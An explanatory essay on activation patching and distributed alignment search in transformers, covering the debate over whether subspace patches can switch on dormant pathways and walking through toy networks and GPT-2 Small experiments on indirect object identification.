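# Dormant pathways and redundancy: what interventions on directions in a neural network do and do not show

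## Interventions on activations, directions and subspaces

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what those numbers represent and how the network computes with them. One of its main tools is the intervention, in which a researcher pauses the computation partway, changes some of the activations, lets the rest of the network run, and observes the effect on the output. Researchers do this because activations carry plenty of information that doesn't affect the output, so finding information inside a network doesn't settle whether the network uses it. Many recent experiments make a very small change, moving the internal state along a single direction out of hundreds or thousands. Their results are easy to misread, whether or not the output changes.

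### The transformer as a running sum

The experiments mostly concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave a now-standard description of how this vector changes. It starts as the token's embedding, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the earlier layers. This running sum is called the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds to it stays there unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the logits determine the probabilities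 of the next token.

Two kinds of layer add to the stream. An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, which are the only components that move information between positions. Each head computes a query vector at the current position, compares it with a key vector from every position up to that point, and copies information from the positions whose keys match best.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream vector by a matrix that expands it, typically to four times its width, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, then multiplies by a second matrix, the down-projection W_out, to return to the stream's width. The intermediate numbers are the layer's neurons. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model, is one of the models interpretability researchers have studied most closely. It has 12 layers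 with 12 attention heads each, a stream 768 numbers wide and 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, so W_out is a 768 × 3,072 matrix. The neurons affect the rest of the network only through W_out, and because it maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, many different neuron states must produce the same output.

Researchers say that a layer "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream's vector by an input matrix, and "writes" to the stream when it adds a vector produced by an output matrix.

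### Directions instead of neurons

A single neuron is usually the wrong place to look for a concept. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for methods that try to separate the different things a network represents, starts from the finding that neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron takes part in representing several unrelated concepts. There is even less reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to represent a concept. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, and rotating every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, would give a network with identical behaviour and entirely different coordinates.

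Researchers therefore look for directions, which are unit vectors in the space of activations. The state's value along a direction v is the dot product v·state. Directions suit the architecture because a layer that reads the state through a matrix only takes dot products between the state and the matrix's rows, and it can do this for any direction as easily as for a single coordinate. A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of one or more directions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode concepts in such subspaces.

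### Patching a component, then a direction

The coarser version of the experiment works on a whole component, meaning a natural unit of the network such as an attention head, an MLP layer, or the residual stream at one token position. Makelov and colleagues illustrate it with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher who wants to know which components supply the city does this:

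1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in". This is the source run.
2. Save the activation of one chosen component.
3. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", the base run, but overwrite that component's activation with the saved one and let everything after it recompute.

If the model now answers "Paris", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is. This is whole-component patching. (The literature also calls patching "interchange intervention", and some variants "causal tracing" or "resample ablation".)

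The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect, because a patch only traces the difference between the two inputs, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre picks out components that handle the landmark, while swapping the English prompt for an Italian one picks out components that handle the language. Neither pair would reveal a component that only registers that the sentence is about a place. Which run receives the copy also matters, since restoring a correct answer in a corrupted run is a different test from breaking it in a clean one.

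Subspace patching copies only the part of the activation that lies in a chosen subspace. For a single direction v the formula is

patched state = base + (v·source − v·base) v

where "base" and "source" stand for the component's activations in the two runs. The patched state has the source run's value along v, and along every direction perpendicular to v it keeps the base run's value.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes only when both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

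h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The answer is yes when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. With (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source, transplanting only the first input should change the answer to yes, since both inputs would then be 1. Copying neuron h₁ from the source run gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is still no. Patching along v = (0.94, 0.34) does change the answer. The source's value along v is 1 and the base's is 0, so the hidden state moves one unit along v, from (−0.34, 0.94) to (0.60, 1.28), and the sum becomes 1.88. The network stores the first input along a single direction, which a search over individual neurons would have missed.

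Directional ablation removes the state's component along v, usually by subtracting (v·state)v, which makes the value zero, or by setting the value to its average over many inputs. Steering adds a multiple of v to the state during a run, without using a source run.

### Learning the direction from the output

In the small example, the angle can be calculated from the weights. In a language model, nobody knows v in advance, and Geiger and colleagues proposed distributed alignment search (DAS) to find it. The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm that the network might implement, with a named intermediate variable. For each pair of base and source inputs, the algorithm gives the answer expected if that variable took its source value while everything else stayed at base. DAS then patches a trial direction or subspace, compares the network's answer with the expected one, and adjusts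 the subspace by gradient descent to reduce the difference. In practice, it learns a rotation of the activation space and swaps a fixed number of the rotated coordinates. The network's weights stay frozen.

The training signal is the output because the researcher knows what the answer should be if the variable changed, but doesn't know where the network stores the variable. The loss therefore rewards any subspace whose patching produces the wanted answer, whether or not the network relies on that subspace without patching.

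The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. One of Geiger and colleagues' experiments gives good evidence for looking beyond neurons. A small network judged whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, equal or unequal. DAS found subspaces for the two equality relations with an accuracy of 100%, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached at most 60%.

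In their second experiment, they fine-tuned BERT (an older language model) to judge whether one sentence follows from another. DAS found a subspace that seemed to represent the relation between two words, such as "dog" entailing "mammal", again with perfect accuracy. But they could then split that subspace almost perfectly into two smaller ones, each holding the identity of one word. So although the patch had worked, it was wrong to describe it as moving a representation of the relation.

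Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on networks with random weights, which performed the equality task at chance. With small hidden layers, accuracy under DAS stayed at chance, but it rose above chance once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. They present this as a check that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. That is fair for the small networks, but the result for the wide ones seems more worrying to me than their framing suggests.

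 The search had found a handle on the output in networks that had never learned the task.

An accuracy figure also needs a baseline. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) extended DAS to learn the size of the subspace too, and applied it to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, on the task of judging whether a price falls between two bounds. A random rotation already scored about 50% for the hypothesis that the model checks the price against each bound, and about 60% for two rival hypotheses. The learned subspaces reached 85% for the bound-checking hypothesis, matching the model's own task accuracy, and peaked at about 72% for the rivals. The gain over the random baseline was therefore about 35 points for the bound-checking hypothesis and only about 12 for the rivals, so the 72% is weak evidence for them.

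### Indirect object identification

Much of the argument about these methods runs through one small task. Take two sentences:

- "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to"
- "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to"

The correct continuation is "Mary" in both cases, because Mary is the indirect object and John, the repeated name, is the subject. Only the order of the names in the opening differs. The task is still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) relies on it partly because its single-token answer makes success easy to score.

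Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 Small does this to a circuit of 26 attention heads, where a circuit is a subset of the network responsible for a behaviour. In outline, early heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before and where. Four S-Inhibition heads (S for subject) in layers 7 and 8 carry this information to the last token position as a signal about which name to avoid. Part of the signal identifies the name itself, but a stronger part identifies whether it came first or second. Name Mover heads in layers 9 and 10 read the signal into their queries, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

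The position signal is convenient to patch because it has only two values. In the first sentence, it means "avoid the second name". Replacing it with the value from the second sentence, "avoid the first name", should make the Name Mover heads copy John instead of Mary, so a successful patch produces the wrong answer.

Researchers measure a patch's effect by the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which equals the logarithm of the odds between the two names. Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 examples, or odds of roughly 35 to 1 for the right name. When they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average activation, the model kept 87% of that difference. The outline of the circuit is therefore well supported, though their harder tests showed that it is incomplete.

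Makelov and colleagues turn this into a score for patches, the fractional logit difference decrease:

decrease = 1 − (logit difference after the patch ÷ logit difference before it)

A patch scores 0% if it changes nothing, 50% if it cuts the difference from 3.5 to 1.75, and 100% if it reduces the difference to zero. A score above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average after the patch, and a negative score means that the patch strengthened its preference for the right name. They also report interchange accuracy, which in this task is the share of patches after which the model predicts the wrong name.

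A patch may score about 50% on the first measure and almost nothing on the second, because shifting half the log odds is a large effect but not enough to change the model's answer. Makelov and colleagues prefer the first, continuous measure because several components often contribute to one signal, and three that each shift half the log odds would together change the answer. However, Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a logit difference can also move because a patch damages the model indiscriminately. Damage that leaves the two names with equal logits would score close to 100% without transferring any information, so it helps to check the individual logits as well.

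### From a result to a claim about use

Researchers intervene on a network to learn how it works without intervention, and they draw one of two inferences. The first is that if a patch works, the network uses the patched direction. Huang and colleagues reason this way when they copy a feature from a prompt about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris. If the model then places Paris in "Asia", they count that as evidence that the feature encodes the continent. The second is that if an ablation does nothing, the network does not use what the researcher removed.

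Makelov and colleagues describe the hope that a patch will work if and only if it changes a faithful representation of the concept in the network's own computation. Both halves of this condition can fail. A patch can work by pushing the state along a dormant direction, one that would change the output if moved but hardly varies in ordinary runs. Changing a part that the network does use can also leave its answer the same. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover heads at once, backup heads took over the copying and the model still favoured the right name.

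## How a patch can switch on an inactive pathway

A patch along a direction v changes a network's output only if the base run and the source run differ along v and some later part of the network responds when the state moves along v. If the runs don't differ along v, the patch copies a value that is already there. A direction that the network uses to carry information has both properties. Makelov and colleagues noticed that a mixture of two directions can also have both, even if the runs differ only along the first and only the second affects the output. Patching along the mixture then changes the output as if the information had changed, although that pathway carries no information in ordinary runs.

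### Disconnected and dormant directions

The definitions start from a component, a subspace of its activations, and a set of inputs on which the researcher studies the network.

A subspace is causally disconnected if setting the activation's component in it to any value leaves the output unchanged. MLP layers are the clearest case. Their neurons affect the rest of the model only through the down-projection W_out, so moving the activations along a vector n with W_out n = 0 changes nothing downstream. These vectors form the null space of W_out, and the directions perpendicular to them form its row space. In GPT-2 Small, the null space has at least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304 dimensions, or three quarters of the neuron activation space. Activations can still vary widely and systematically with the input along directions in the null space.

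The subspace is dormant if patching in values from other inputs in the set almost never changes the output much, but some value that those inputs don't produce would change it substantially. Dormancy therefore depends on the inputs, and a direction that is dormant on sentences about Mary and John may affect the output on computer code. A direction in the null space of W_out, by contrast, is disconnected on every input.

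For the algebra, Makelov and colleagues use a simpler condition, that the value along a dormant direction is about the same in both runs. A direction that varies only over a range to which the later layers don't react is dormant by the formal definition but not by the simpler condition. The derivation below requires the simpler condition.

### The algebra of the mixture

Let d be a disconnected unit vector and m a dormant one, at right angles to each other, and let the researcher patch along

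v = cos(a) d + sin(a) m

where the angle a sets the proportions. Write Δ for the difference between the runs along d, that is, d·source − d·base. Along m there is no difference, so the runs differ along v by cos(a) Δ, and the patch formula gives

patched state = base + cos(a) Δ v
= base + cos²(a) Δ d + sin(a) cos(a) Δ m

The term in d has no effect, because d is disconnected. The term in m moves the state along the dormant direction by sin(a) cos(a) Δ, even though the base and source runs have the same value along that direction. This shift comes from the difference between the runs along d. In an MLP layer, the shift changes the output by sin(a) cos(a) Δ times W_out m, a contribution that the layer makes in neither run.

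The patch has no effect at a = 0, where the direction is purely disconnected and nothing responds to it, or at a = 90 degrees, where the direction is purely dormant and there is no difference to copy. The product sin(a) cos(a) equals ½ sin(2a), so the push is greatest at 45 degrees, where the disconnected and dormant components have equal weight. Makelov and colleagues prove this for a dormant direction along which every input has the same value.

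The peak is broad, with the push still at 87% of its maximum at 30 degrees and 34% even at 10 degrees. Distributed alignment search therefore doesn't need a finely balanced mixture to get a result. Once it has an uneven mixture, the gradient moves it towards equal weights.

The formula also limits the effect, because at most half of the difference along d reaches m. A mixture can therefore have a large effect only if activations vary a lot along the disconnected direction, the later layers are very sensitive to the dormant direction, or there is some of both.

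Real directions are only approximately dormant. If the runs differ by a small amount ε along m, patching along the mixture pushes the state along m by sin(a) cos(a) Δ + sin²(a) ε, while patching along m alone pushes it by ε. When Δ is much larger than ε, the effect mostly disappears once the researcher removes the disconnected part. The null-space test relies on this. The researcher splits v into its null-space and row-space parts, patches along the row-space part alone, and checks whether the effect remains.

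Using a larger subspace does not by itself stop the patch from switching on the inactive pathway. If a researcher added to v any number of directions along which the two runs barely differ, the patch would work as before, because it changes almost nothing along them. The effect vanishes only if the subspace contains d and m as separate directions. The patch then sets the value along each one to its source value, which for m is the value the base run already had.

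### A network with three hidden units

The smallest example that Makelov and colleagues give is a network that takes in one number x, computes three hidden units, and outputs one number. The hidden state is (x, 0, x) and the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the network copies its input, since 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x.

Unit 1 holds x, but its output weight is zero, so it is disconnected. Unit 2 has an output weight of 2 but is zero for every input, so it is dormant. Unit 3 holds x and passes it on.

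For a base input x = 1 and a source input x′ = 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). A patch that replaces the input's value should change the output from 1 to 5. Patching unit 3 does this by changing the hidden state to (1, 0, 5).

We can also patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2, the equal mixture of units 1 and 2. The value along this direction is 1/√2 in the base run and 5/√2 in the source run. Multiplying the difference, 4/√2, by the direction gives (2, 2, 0), and adding this to the base run's hidden state gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1·1 = 5, the same as when we patched unit 3. But unit 3 is still 1 here and contributes only 1 to the output. The other 4 comes through unit 2, which is zero in every ordinary run.

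| What the patch copies | Hidden state after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (base run) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| the whole plane of units 1 and 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

Two of these patches succeed perfectly, and there are many more. A formula that does not appear in the published discussion, but follows directly from the patch formula, gives the output after a patch along any unit vector v in this network:

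output = x + (x′ − x) · (v·(1, 0, 1)) · (v·(0, 2, 1))

The first dot product measures how much the hidden state varies along v as the input changes, and the second measures how strongly the output responds to changes along v. The patch reproduces the source run's output whenever their product is 1, which is true along a continuous curve of directions. The curve includes unit 3, (1, 1, 0)/√2, and (1, 0, 1)/√2, the last of which spans the line containing every hidden state the network reaches. A search that scores directions only by the output gives unit 3 the same score as every other direction on the curve.

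### The same plane as two directions that cancel

The last two rows of the table allow a competing description of the same network. Patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 adds (2, −2, 0) to the hidden state and moves the output from 1 to −3, a shift of −4. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 shifts the output by +4. Patching the whole plane that contains both directions leaves the output at 1 because the two shifts cancel.

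So perhaps nothing here is dormant. In an ordinary run, the state's value along each of the two directions is x/√2. The output weights have a value of √2 along (1, 1, 0)/√2 and −√2 along (1, −1, 0)/√2, so the two directions contribute +x and −x to the output, and unit 3 contributes another x. On this reading, the network computes x − x + x. Both directions carry the input and affect the output, but their effects cancel exactly. The patch then changes the value along one of two directions that normally vary together, rather than switching on an inactive pathway.

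Makelov and colleagues raise this reading themselves, and several of the researchers who developed distributed alignment search defend it in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They treat the network as a case of x − x + x, which copies its input in two different ways, and they say a researcher may legitimately find either one.

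Cancellation between components is plausible. Suppose a layer has two attention heads, and one raises the score of the right answer by as much as the other lowers it. Patching the whole layer would do nothing and patching one head would do a lot, but we would still consider that head's effect real. Components do oppose each other in practice. For example, the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for indirect object identification includes heads that lower the score of the right name.

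Both descriptions fit every number in the table. Adding and subtracting a disconnected direction and a dormant one gives two directions whose effects cancel. Conversely, if two directions cancel exactly and vary equally with the input, a researcher can convert them back into a disconnected direction and a dormant one. Any reason to prefer one description must therefore come from something about the network other than this algebra.

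### Why unused MLP layers are likely to contain such directions

The three-unit network is contrived, so the mechanism would be a curiosity if trained networks rarely had the right pair of directions. Makelov and colleagues argue that they have it all the time. Their argument concerns an MLP layer that sits between two components which communicate through the residual stream, when the layer itself plays no part in the exchange. This arrangement is common, because the components of known circuits are often several layers apart and most layers do little for any one task. The argument needs these assumptions:

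1. A feature of the input with two values affects the output. An example is whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence.
2. One direction r in the residual stream carries this feature. The values along r separate the two classes of input, and resetting the value to one typical of the other class has the same effect on the output as changing the feature in the input.
3. This is true of the same r at every layer between the sending and the receiving component.
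4. The MLP layer in between isn't used for the task.

The layer's neurons then need to have a direction that could affect the output and a disconnected direction that varies with the feature.

A direction with an effect is easy to find if W_out has full rank, meaning that its outputs can point anywhere in the residual stream. There is then some vector u of neuron activations with W_out u = r, so moving the activations along u changes the stream along r, the direction the receiving component responds to. The full-rank assumption seems to hold for GPT-2 Small. Makelov and colleagues computed the 100 smallest singular values of the MLP matrices in all 12 layers, which measure how much a matrix stretches the directions it stretches least, and nearly all were well above zero.

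They infer that u is dormant from the fact that the layer isn't used, which doesn't quite follow. If u is the shortest vector that W_out maps to r, it lies in the row space of W_out, and the layer's output fixes the state's value along every direction in that space. So u is dormant if the layer's output hardly varies with the feature. But a layer could be useless for a task and still write something related to the feature into a part of the stream that no later component reads, and then the value along u might vary too.

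It is harder to show that a disconnected direction separates the two classes of input. The layer multiplies the stream by its input matrix W_in, after a normalisation step that is close to linear. Because W_in has full rank, if the classes are separable by a flat boundary in the stream, they are also separable just before the nonlinearity. (A flat boundary means that one direction has higher values for one class than for the other.) GELU, the nonlinear function that GPT-2 applies to each neuron, could destroy this separability. So could discarding everything outside the null space, which the argument requires because only null-space directions are guaranteed to be disconnected.

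To check, Makelov and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on web text and compared the geometry of the activations before the nonlinearity with their geometry after the nonlinearity and the projection onto the null space. At each stage, they took the activations at four token positions, subtracted the second from the first and the fourth from the third, and computed the dot product of the two differences. In every layer except the first, a straight line fitted to 250,000 such sets of four predicted the later dot products from the earlier ones with an r² of about 0.8 or more.

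They then prove that if the dot products matched exactly up to a constant positive factor, classes that a flat boundary could separate before the transformation could still be separated by one afterward. This is because a separating direction can be written as a weighted sum of differences between examples. The same weighted sum of the transformed differences separates the transformed examples, since the transformation multiplies all the dot products involved by the same positive factor. An r² of 0.8 isn't an exact match, so the theorem makes the conclusion plausible but doesn't establish it.

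Two more experiments test the nonlinearity alone, since they used all the neurons and not just the null-space part. In the first, a linear regression on the neuron activations recovered the stream's value along a randomly chosen direction with an average R² of 0.71 on held-out data. In the second, a linear classifier was trained on the neurons to tell whether the stream had been shifted forwards or backwards along a random direction. It was right 83% of the time when the shift was one thousandth of the stream's length, and 99.6% of the time when it was one tenth. So the nonlinearity preserves information about random directions fairly well, and there is little reason to think it would do worse with a direction carrying a real feature.

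Patching along a direction that mixes the two parts should act like changing the feature. In the version of their work published at ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, Makelov and colleagues call this argument informal and say that they do not prove it. It seems to be a convincing argument that such directions exist, but it is much less informative about how strong they are, which depends on how far the null-space direction varies and how strongly W_out passes on the push. They acknowledge that patching may have a smaller effect than changing the feature itself.

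The argument depends little on what the layer has learned. It requires W_in and W_out to have full rank and the nonlinearity not to destroy too much information, so random matrices would work just as well. In one version of the experiment, the team replaced the weights of GPT-2 Small's layer 8 MLP with random ones and could still find a direction that worked.

### Does the third unit fail the null-space test?

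In their reply, Wu and colleagues apply the null-space test to unit 3 of the small network, the unit that everyone agrees carries the signal. If unit 3 fails, the test rules out good explanations as well as bad ones.

They split the direction (0, 0, 1) into a part in the null space of the output weights, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part in their row space, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With x = 1 and x′ = 5, patching unit 3 gives an output of 5. Using only the row-space part in the patch formula gives 1.8. This removes four fifths of the effect, so unit 3 counts as illusory by the test's standard.

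The 1.8 is correct for the vector they used, but that vector has a length of about 0.45, and the patch formula copies a value fully only along a vector of length 1. For a vector of length L, the formula moves the state only L² of the way, because the dot product and the step each scale with L. Here L² is 0.2, so the output moves by a fifth of the full 4 units, from 1 to 1.8.

Neither side has published the calculation at unit length, but it takes two lines. Rescaled, the row-space part is (0, 2, 1)/√5. The runs differ along it by 4/√5, so the patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8), the hidden state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2·1.6 + 1.8 = 5. Unit 3 passes. The trouble is that (1, 1, 0)/√2, the supposedly illusory direction, passes as well:

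| Direction | Length of its row-space part | Output when the part stays short | Output at unit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| unit 3 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0.63 | 2.6 | 5 |

Only the 1.8 comes from the reply. Without rescaling, unit 3 actually does worse on the test than the illusory direction.

Wu and colleagues add in a footnote that the original code rescales both parts, and that this would make the illusory effect even larger. In the arithmetic above, rescaling instead shrinks the gap between the full patch and the row-space patch from 3.2 to zero. Their claim may come from a shortcut formula they derive for the gap, which multiplies the difference along the null-space part by the effect of the row-space part. With the rescaled vectors, the formula gives 8 instead of 3.2, but it is valid only if the two parts add up to the original direction, and after rescaling they don't.

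The test can't distinguish the two directions here because the network has a single output, so the row space of its output weights is a line. Every direction that affects the output has the same row-space part, up to its length and sign, and patching along that part always gives 5. In GPT-2 Small, the row space of W_out has up to 768 dimensions, so different directions can have different row-space parts, and the test can give different results for them.

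The objection is therefore arithmetically wrong, but it does expose a flaw in the example. Makelov and colleagues' labels for the units don't match the null space and the row space. Unit 2 is dormant but isn't in the row space, and the row-space line (0, 2, 1)/√5 isn't dormant, because the state's value along it is x/√5, which changes with every input. Their small network shows how a mixture can produce an effect, but not how to use the null space to detect one.

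### Whether "illusion" is the right word

In their reply, Wu and colleagues also make a wider argument that doesn't depend on the figure of 1.8. They point out that nothing keeps a network's activations out of the null space of whatever comes next. Earlier layers determine the directions in which activations vary, later layers determine which directions affect the output, and in general the two sets won't match, so a faithful representation will usually have a component in the null space. They agree that directions of the kind described above must be common in MLP layers, and regard this as a fact about the geometry of representations that interpretability methods ought to reveal.

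They are right about the geometry, but this refutes only a cruder test, one that treats any direction with a null-space part as suspicious. Under the test at issue, a direction is suspicious if the effect depends on its null-space part, so that the effect collapses when the researcher patches only along the part the network can read. Unit 3 has a large null-space part, but at unit length the patch works without it.

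They also say that patches operate by construction on the set of states that the data can produce. This is true of the values that a patch copies, but not of the state it creates. The small network only produces states of the form (x, 0, x), and the patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 creates (3, 2, 1). Patching unit 3 also creates a state that no input produces, (1, 0, 5). Creating such a state can't be what makes a patch illusory, because then nearly every patch along a direction would be illusory.

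Wu and colleagues' more difficult challenge is that one network can support several correct explanations. In causal abstraction, the framework behind distributed alignment search, a simple algorithm explains a network if interventions on the two have matching effects. According to Wu and colleagues, such matches show only that a given set of interventions fails to tell the network and the algorithm apart, not that they have the same structure. In the small network, a researcher can match the variable x to unit 3, or rotate the coordinates and match it to (1, 1, 0)/√2. Matching all the hidden units at once would narrow the choice, because intervening on the second coordinate has different effects in the two versions. But Wu and colleagues expect that complex models will still have more than one fully correct abstraction.

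Other work supports that expectation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied small networks trained on Boolean functions. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single algorithm could match different subspaces of one network.

Makelov and colleagues had already shown how far the choice of coordinates matters in their own example. They rotate the hidden layer so that its axes are

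- (1, 1, 0)/√2, which varies with the input and affects the output
- (−1, 1, −2)/√6, which varies with the input but has no effect
- (−1, 1, 1)/√3, which has an effect but is always zero.

In the rotated network, the direction that looked illusory carries the whole signal, and the other two axes are a disconnected direction and a dormant one. Unit 3 is a mixture of those two, with weights of about −0.82 and 0.58. Someone who started with the rotated network would therefore say that patching unit 3 worked by activating a dormant pathway. The authors accept that the labels are artificial in this example.

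Makelov and colleagues justify the word "illusion" by arguing that in real transformers, some choices of coordinates are better than others. In GPT-2 Small, attention heads write the signal about the names, and an MLP layer contains the mixture. A rotation that made the mixture look like the true carrier would have to combine the MLP layer's neurons with activations from elsewhere in the network. They object to this because heads and MLP layers seem to do different kinds of work. Tasks that manipulate text in the prompt, such as picking the right name, rely mostly on heads, while studies of MLP layers have so far linked them to recalling facts and common word pairs. An explanation that mixes the two would be more complicated and less principled.

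They acknowledge that this is an assumption about what makes a good explanation. They also admit that nobody has a satisfactory definition of the true mechanistic explanation to use as a standard for calling another one illusory, and that explanations in terms of components don't automatically take precedence over explanations in terms of subspaces. Someone who doesn't accept components as the units of explanation can keep the x − x + x reading without contradicting any measurement.

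They also have reasons for doubting that reading in real networks, some better than others. One is that strong features that cancel almost exactly should be rare. But a cancelling pair exists wherever there is a disconnected and a dormant direction, so no coincidence is required. The argument shows at most that training is unlikely to have produced the pair as two separate features.

A better reason for doubt is that the directions don't depend on what the layer has learned. If a search also finds one in a layer with random weights, finding one in the trained layer is poor evidence that training put anything there. The sparsity of circuits is another reason. Studies have found that most layers contribute little to any given task, but if every MLP layer between two communicating components contains such a direction, taking each direction at face value implies that all of those layers take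 part in the task. One particular layer may still be involved, but it's very unlikely that they all are.

The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Both sides accept that the directions exist, that they are common and that patching them changes the output. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the ICLR version. In that version, Makelov and colleagues keep "illusion" in the title and write that setting the value of a subspace can "fabricate" a variable instead of finding one that the model uses.

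## Experiments in GPT-2: an unused layer and a used direction

The algebra shows that a patch can work through an inactive pathway, but not that a search in a trained model would find such a patch. Makelov and colleagues tested this on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. They ran the same search in two places, one that seems to play no part in the task and one that has to carry the position signal, and tested both resulting directions in the same way.

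### Two searches for one signal

Both places are at the last token position in layer 8, the ninth of twelve layers (numbering starts at 0). They come after the S-Inhibition heads that write the position signal and before the Name Mover heads that read it. The first search covered the neurons of the layer's MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task. The second covered the residual stream after layer 8.

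In each place, Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to learn a single direction for name position, meaning whether the repeated name came first or second. They trained on several hundred pairs of prompts built from two sentence templates and tested on a third. They also split their 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places in half, so the test prompts shared none of these with the training prompts. A direction that works on the test prompts therefore can't depend on particular names. The templates are still similar, with the two names always at the same token positions, though the team says the results also hold for shifted templates.

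Half of the training pairs used the same two names in both prompts, and half used four different names. The search favored patches that raised the logit of the name that would be correct if the position signal came from the source run. The team tested patches only between prompts that differ in the order of the names, like the two sentences about Mary and John. Without a patch, GPT-2 Small gives the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one in about 99% of the test prompts, and the average logit difference is about 3.3.

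In the table, the first figure in each cell is the fractional logit difference decrease, and the figure in brackets is the interchange accuracy.

| What the patch copies | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| the learned direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| its row-space part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| its null-space part | 0% (0.0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |
| the whole activation | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

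### The direction in the MLP layer

Patching along the learned direction in the MLP removes almost half of the model's preference for the right name, lowering the odds from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1. From this result alone, one might conclude that the layer holds much of the position signal.

Patching the whole layer should then have a similar effect, since it copies everything the layer sends on. Instead, it raises the preference for the right name by 8%. So the layer as a whole doesn't pass the position signal on, and if anything, its ordinary output works slightly against the right answer. Two parts of the layer could still carry the signal and cancel each other out, as in the x − x + x reading.

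The null-space row had to be zero because that part of the direction cannot affect anything later in the network, so the result only confirms that the calculation works. In the row-space row, dropping the null-space part cuts the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. If the layer's output carried the signal along this direction, the effect should have changed little, because the dropped part never reaches the output.

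The remaining 13.5% means that the row-space part is only approximately dormant. We can roughly estimate the null space's share of the full effect from the lengths of the learned direction's two parts, which are about 0.65 in the null space and 0.75 in the row space. By the formula for an approximately dormant direction, a patch along the mixture keeps 0.75², or 56%, of the push that the row-space patch produces alone. If the effect is proportional to the push, the row-space part accounts for about 8 of the 46.7 points. The other 39 or so come from the null-space part, a difference between the runs that never reaches the rest of the network.

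The lengths also fit the prediction that a search will move towards equal weights. The null space takes up three quarters of this layer's dimensions, so a random direction would have lengths of about 0.87 and 0.5.

Makelov and colleagues also checked the activations and found that prompts with the two name orders separate much more clearly along the null-space part than along the row-space part. They then measured how much the layer writes along the direction in the residual stream that the Name Mover heads respond to. In ordinary runs this amount depends only weakly on the order of the names, but after the patch it depends on the order strongly and in the opposite sense. The patch therefore makes the layer produce a signal that it doesn't normally produce.

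### The direction in the residual stream

Patching the direction in the residual stream has a much larger effect. After the patch, the model on average assigns a higher probability to the wrong name, at odds of nearly 4 to 1, and it gives the wrong name in about three quarters of cases. The effect falls only from 140.7% to 127.5% in the null-space test.

This test needs a different definition of the null space, because the later layers together read every direction in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues used the query matrices of the three main Name Mover heads, which read 192 of the 768 dimensions, and counted everything else as null space. Other heads can still read the rest, which probably explains why patching the null-space part has an effect of 13.9% instead of zero. This makes the test less strict than the one in the MLP, where the null space is exact, but the learned direction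 could still easily have failed it. In both cases the readable part is a quarter of the dimensions, so a random direction would have about half its length there, while this one has 91%.

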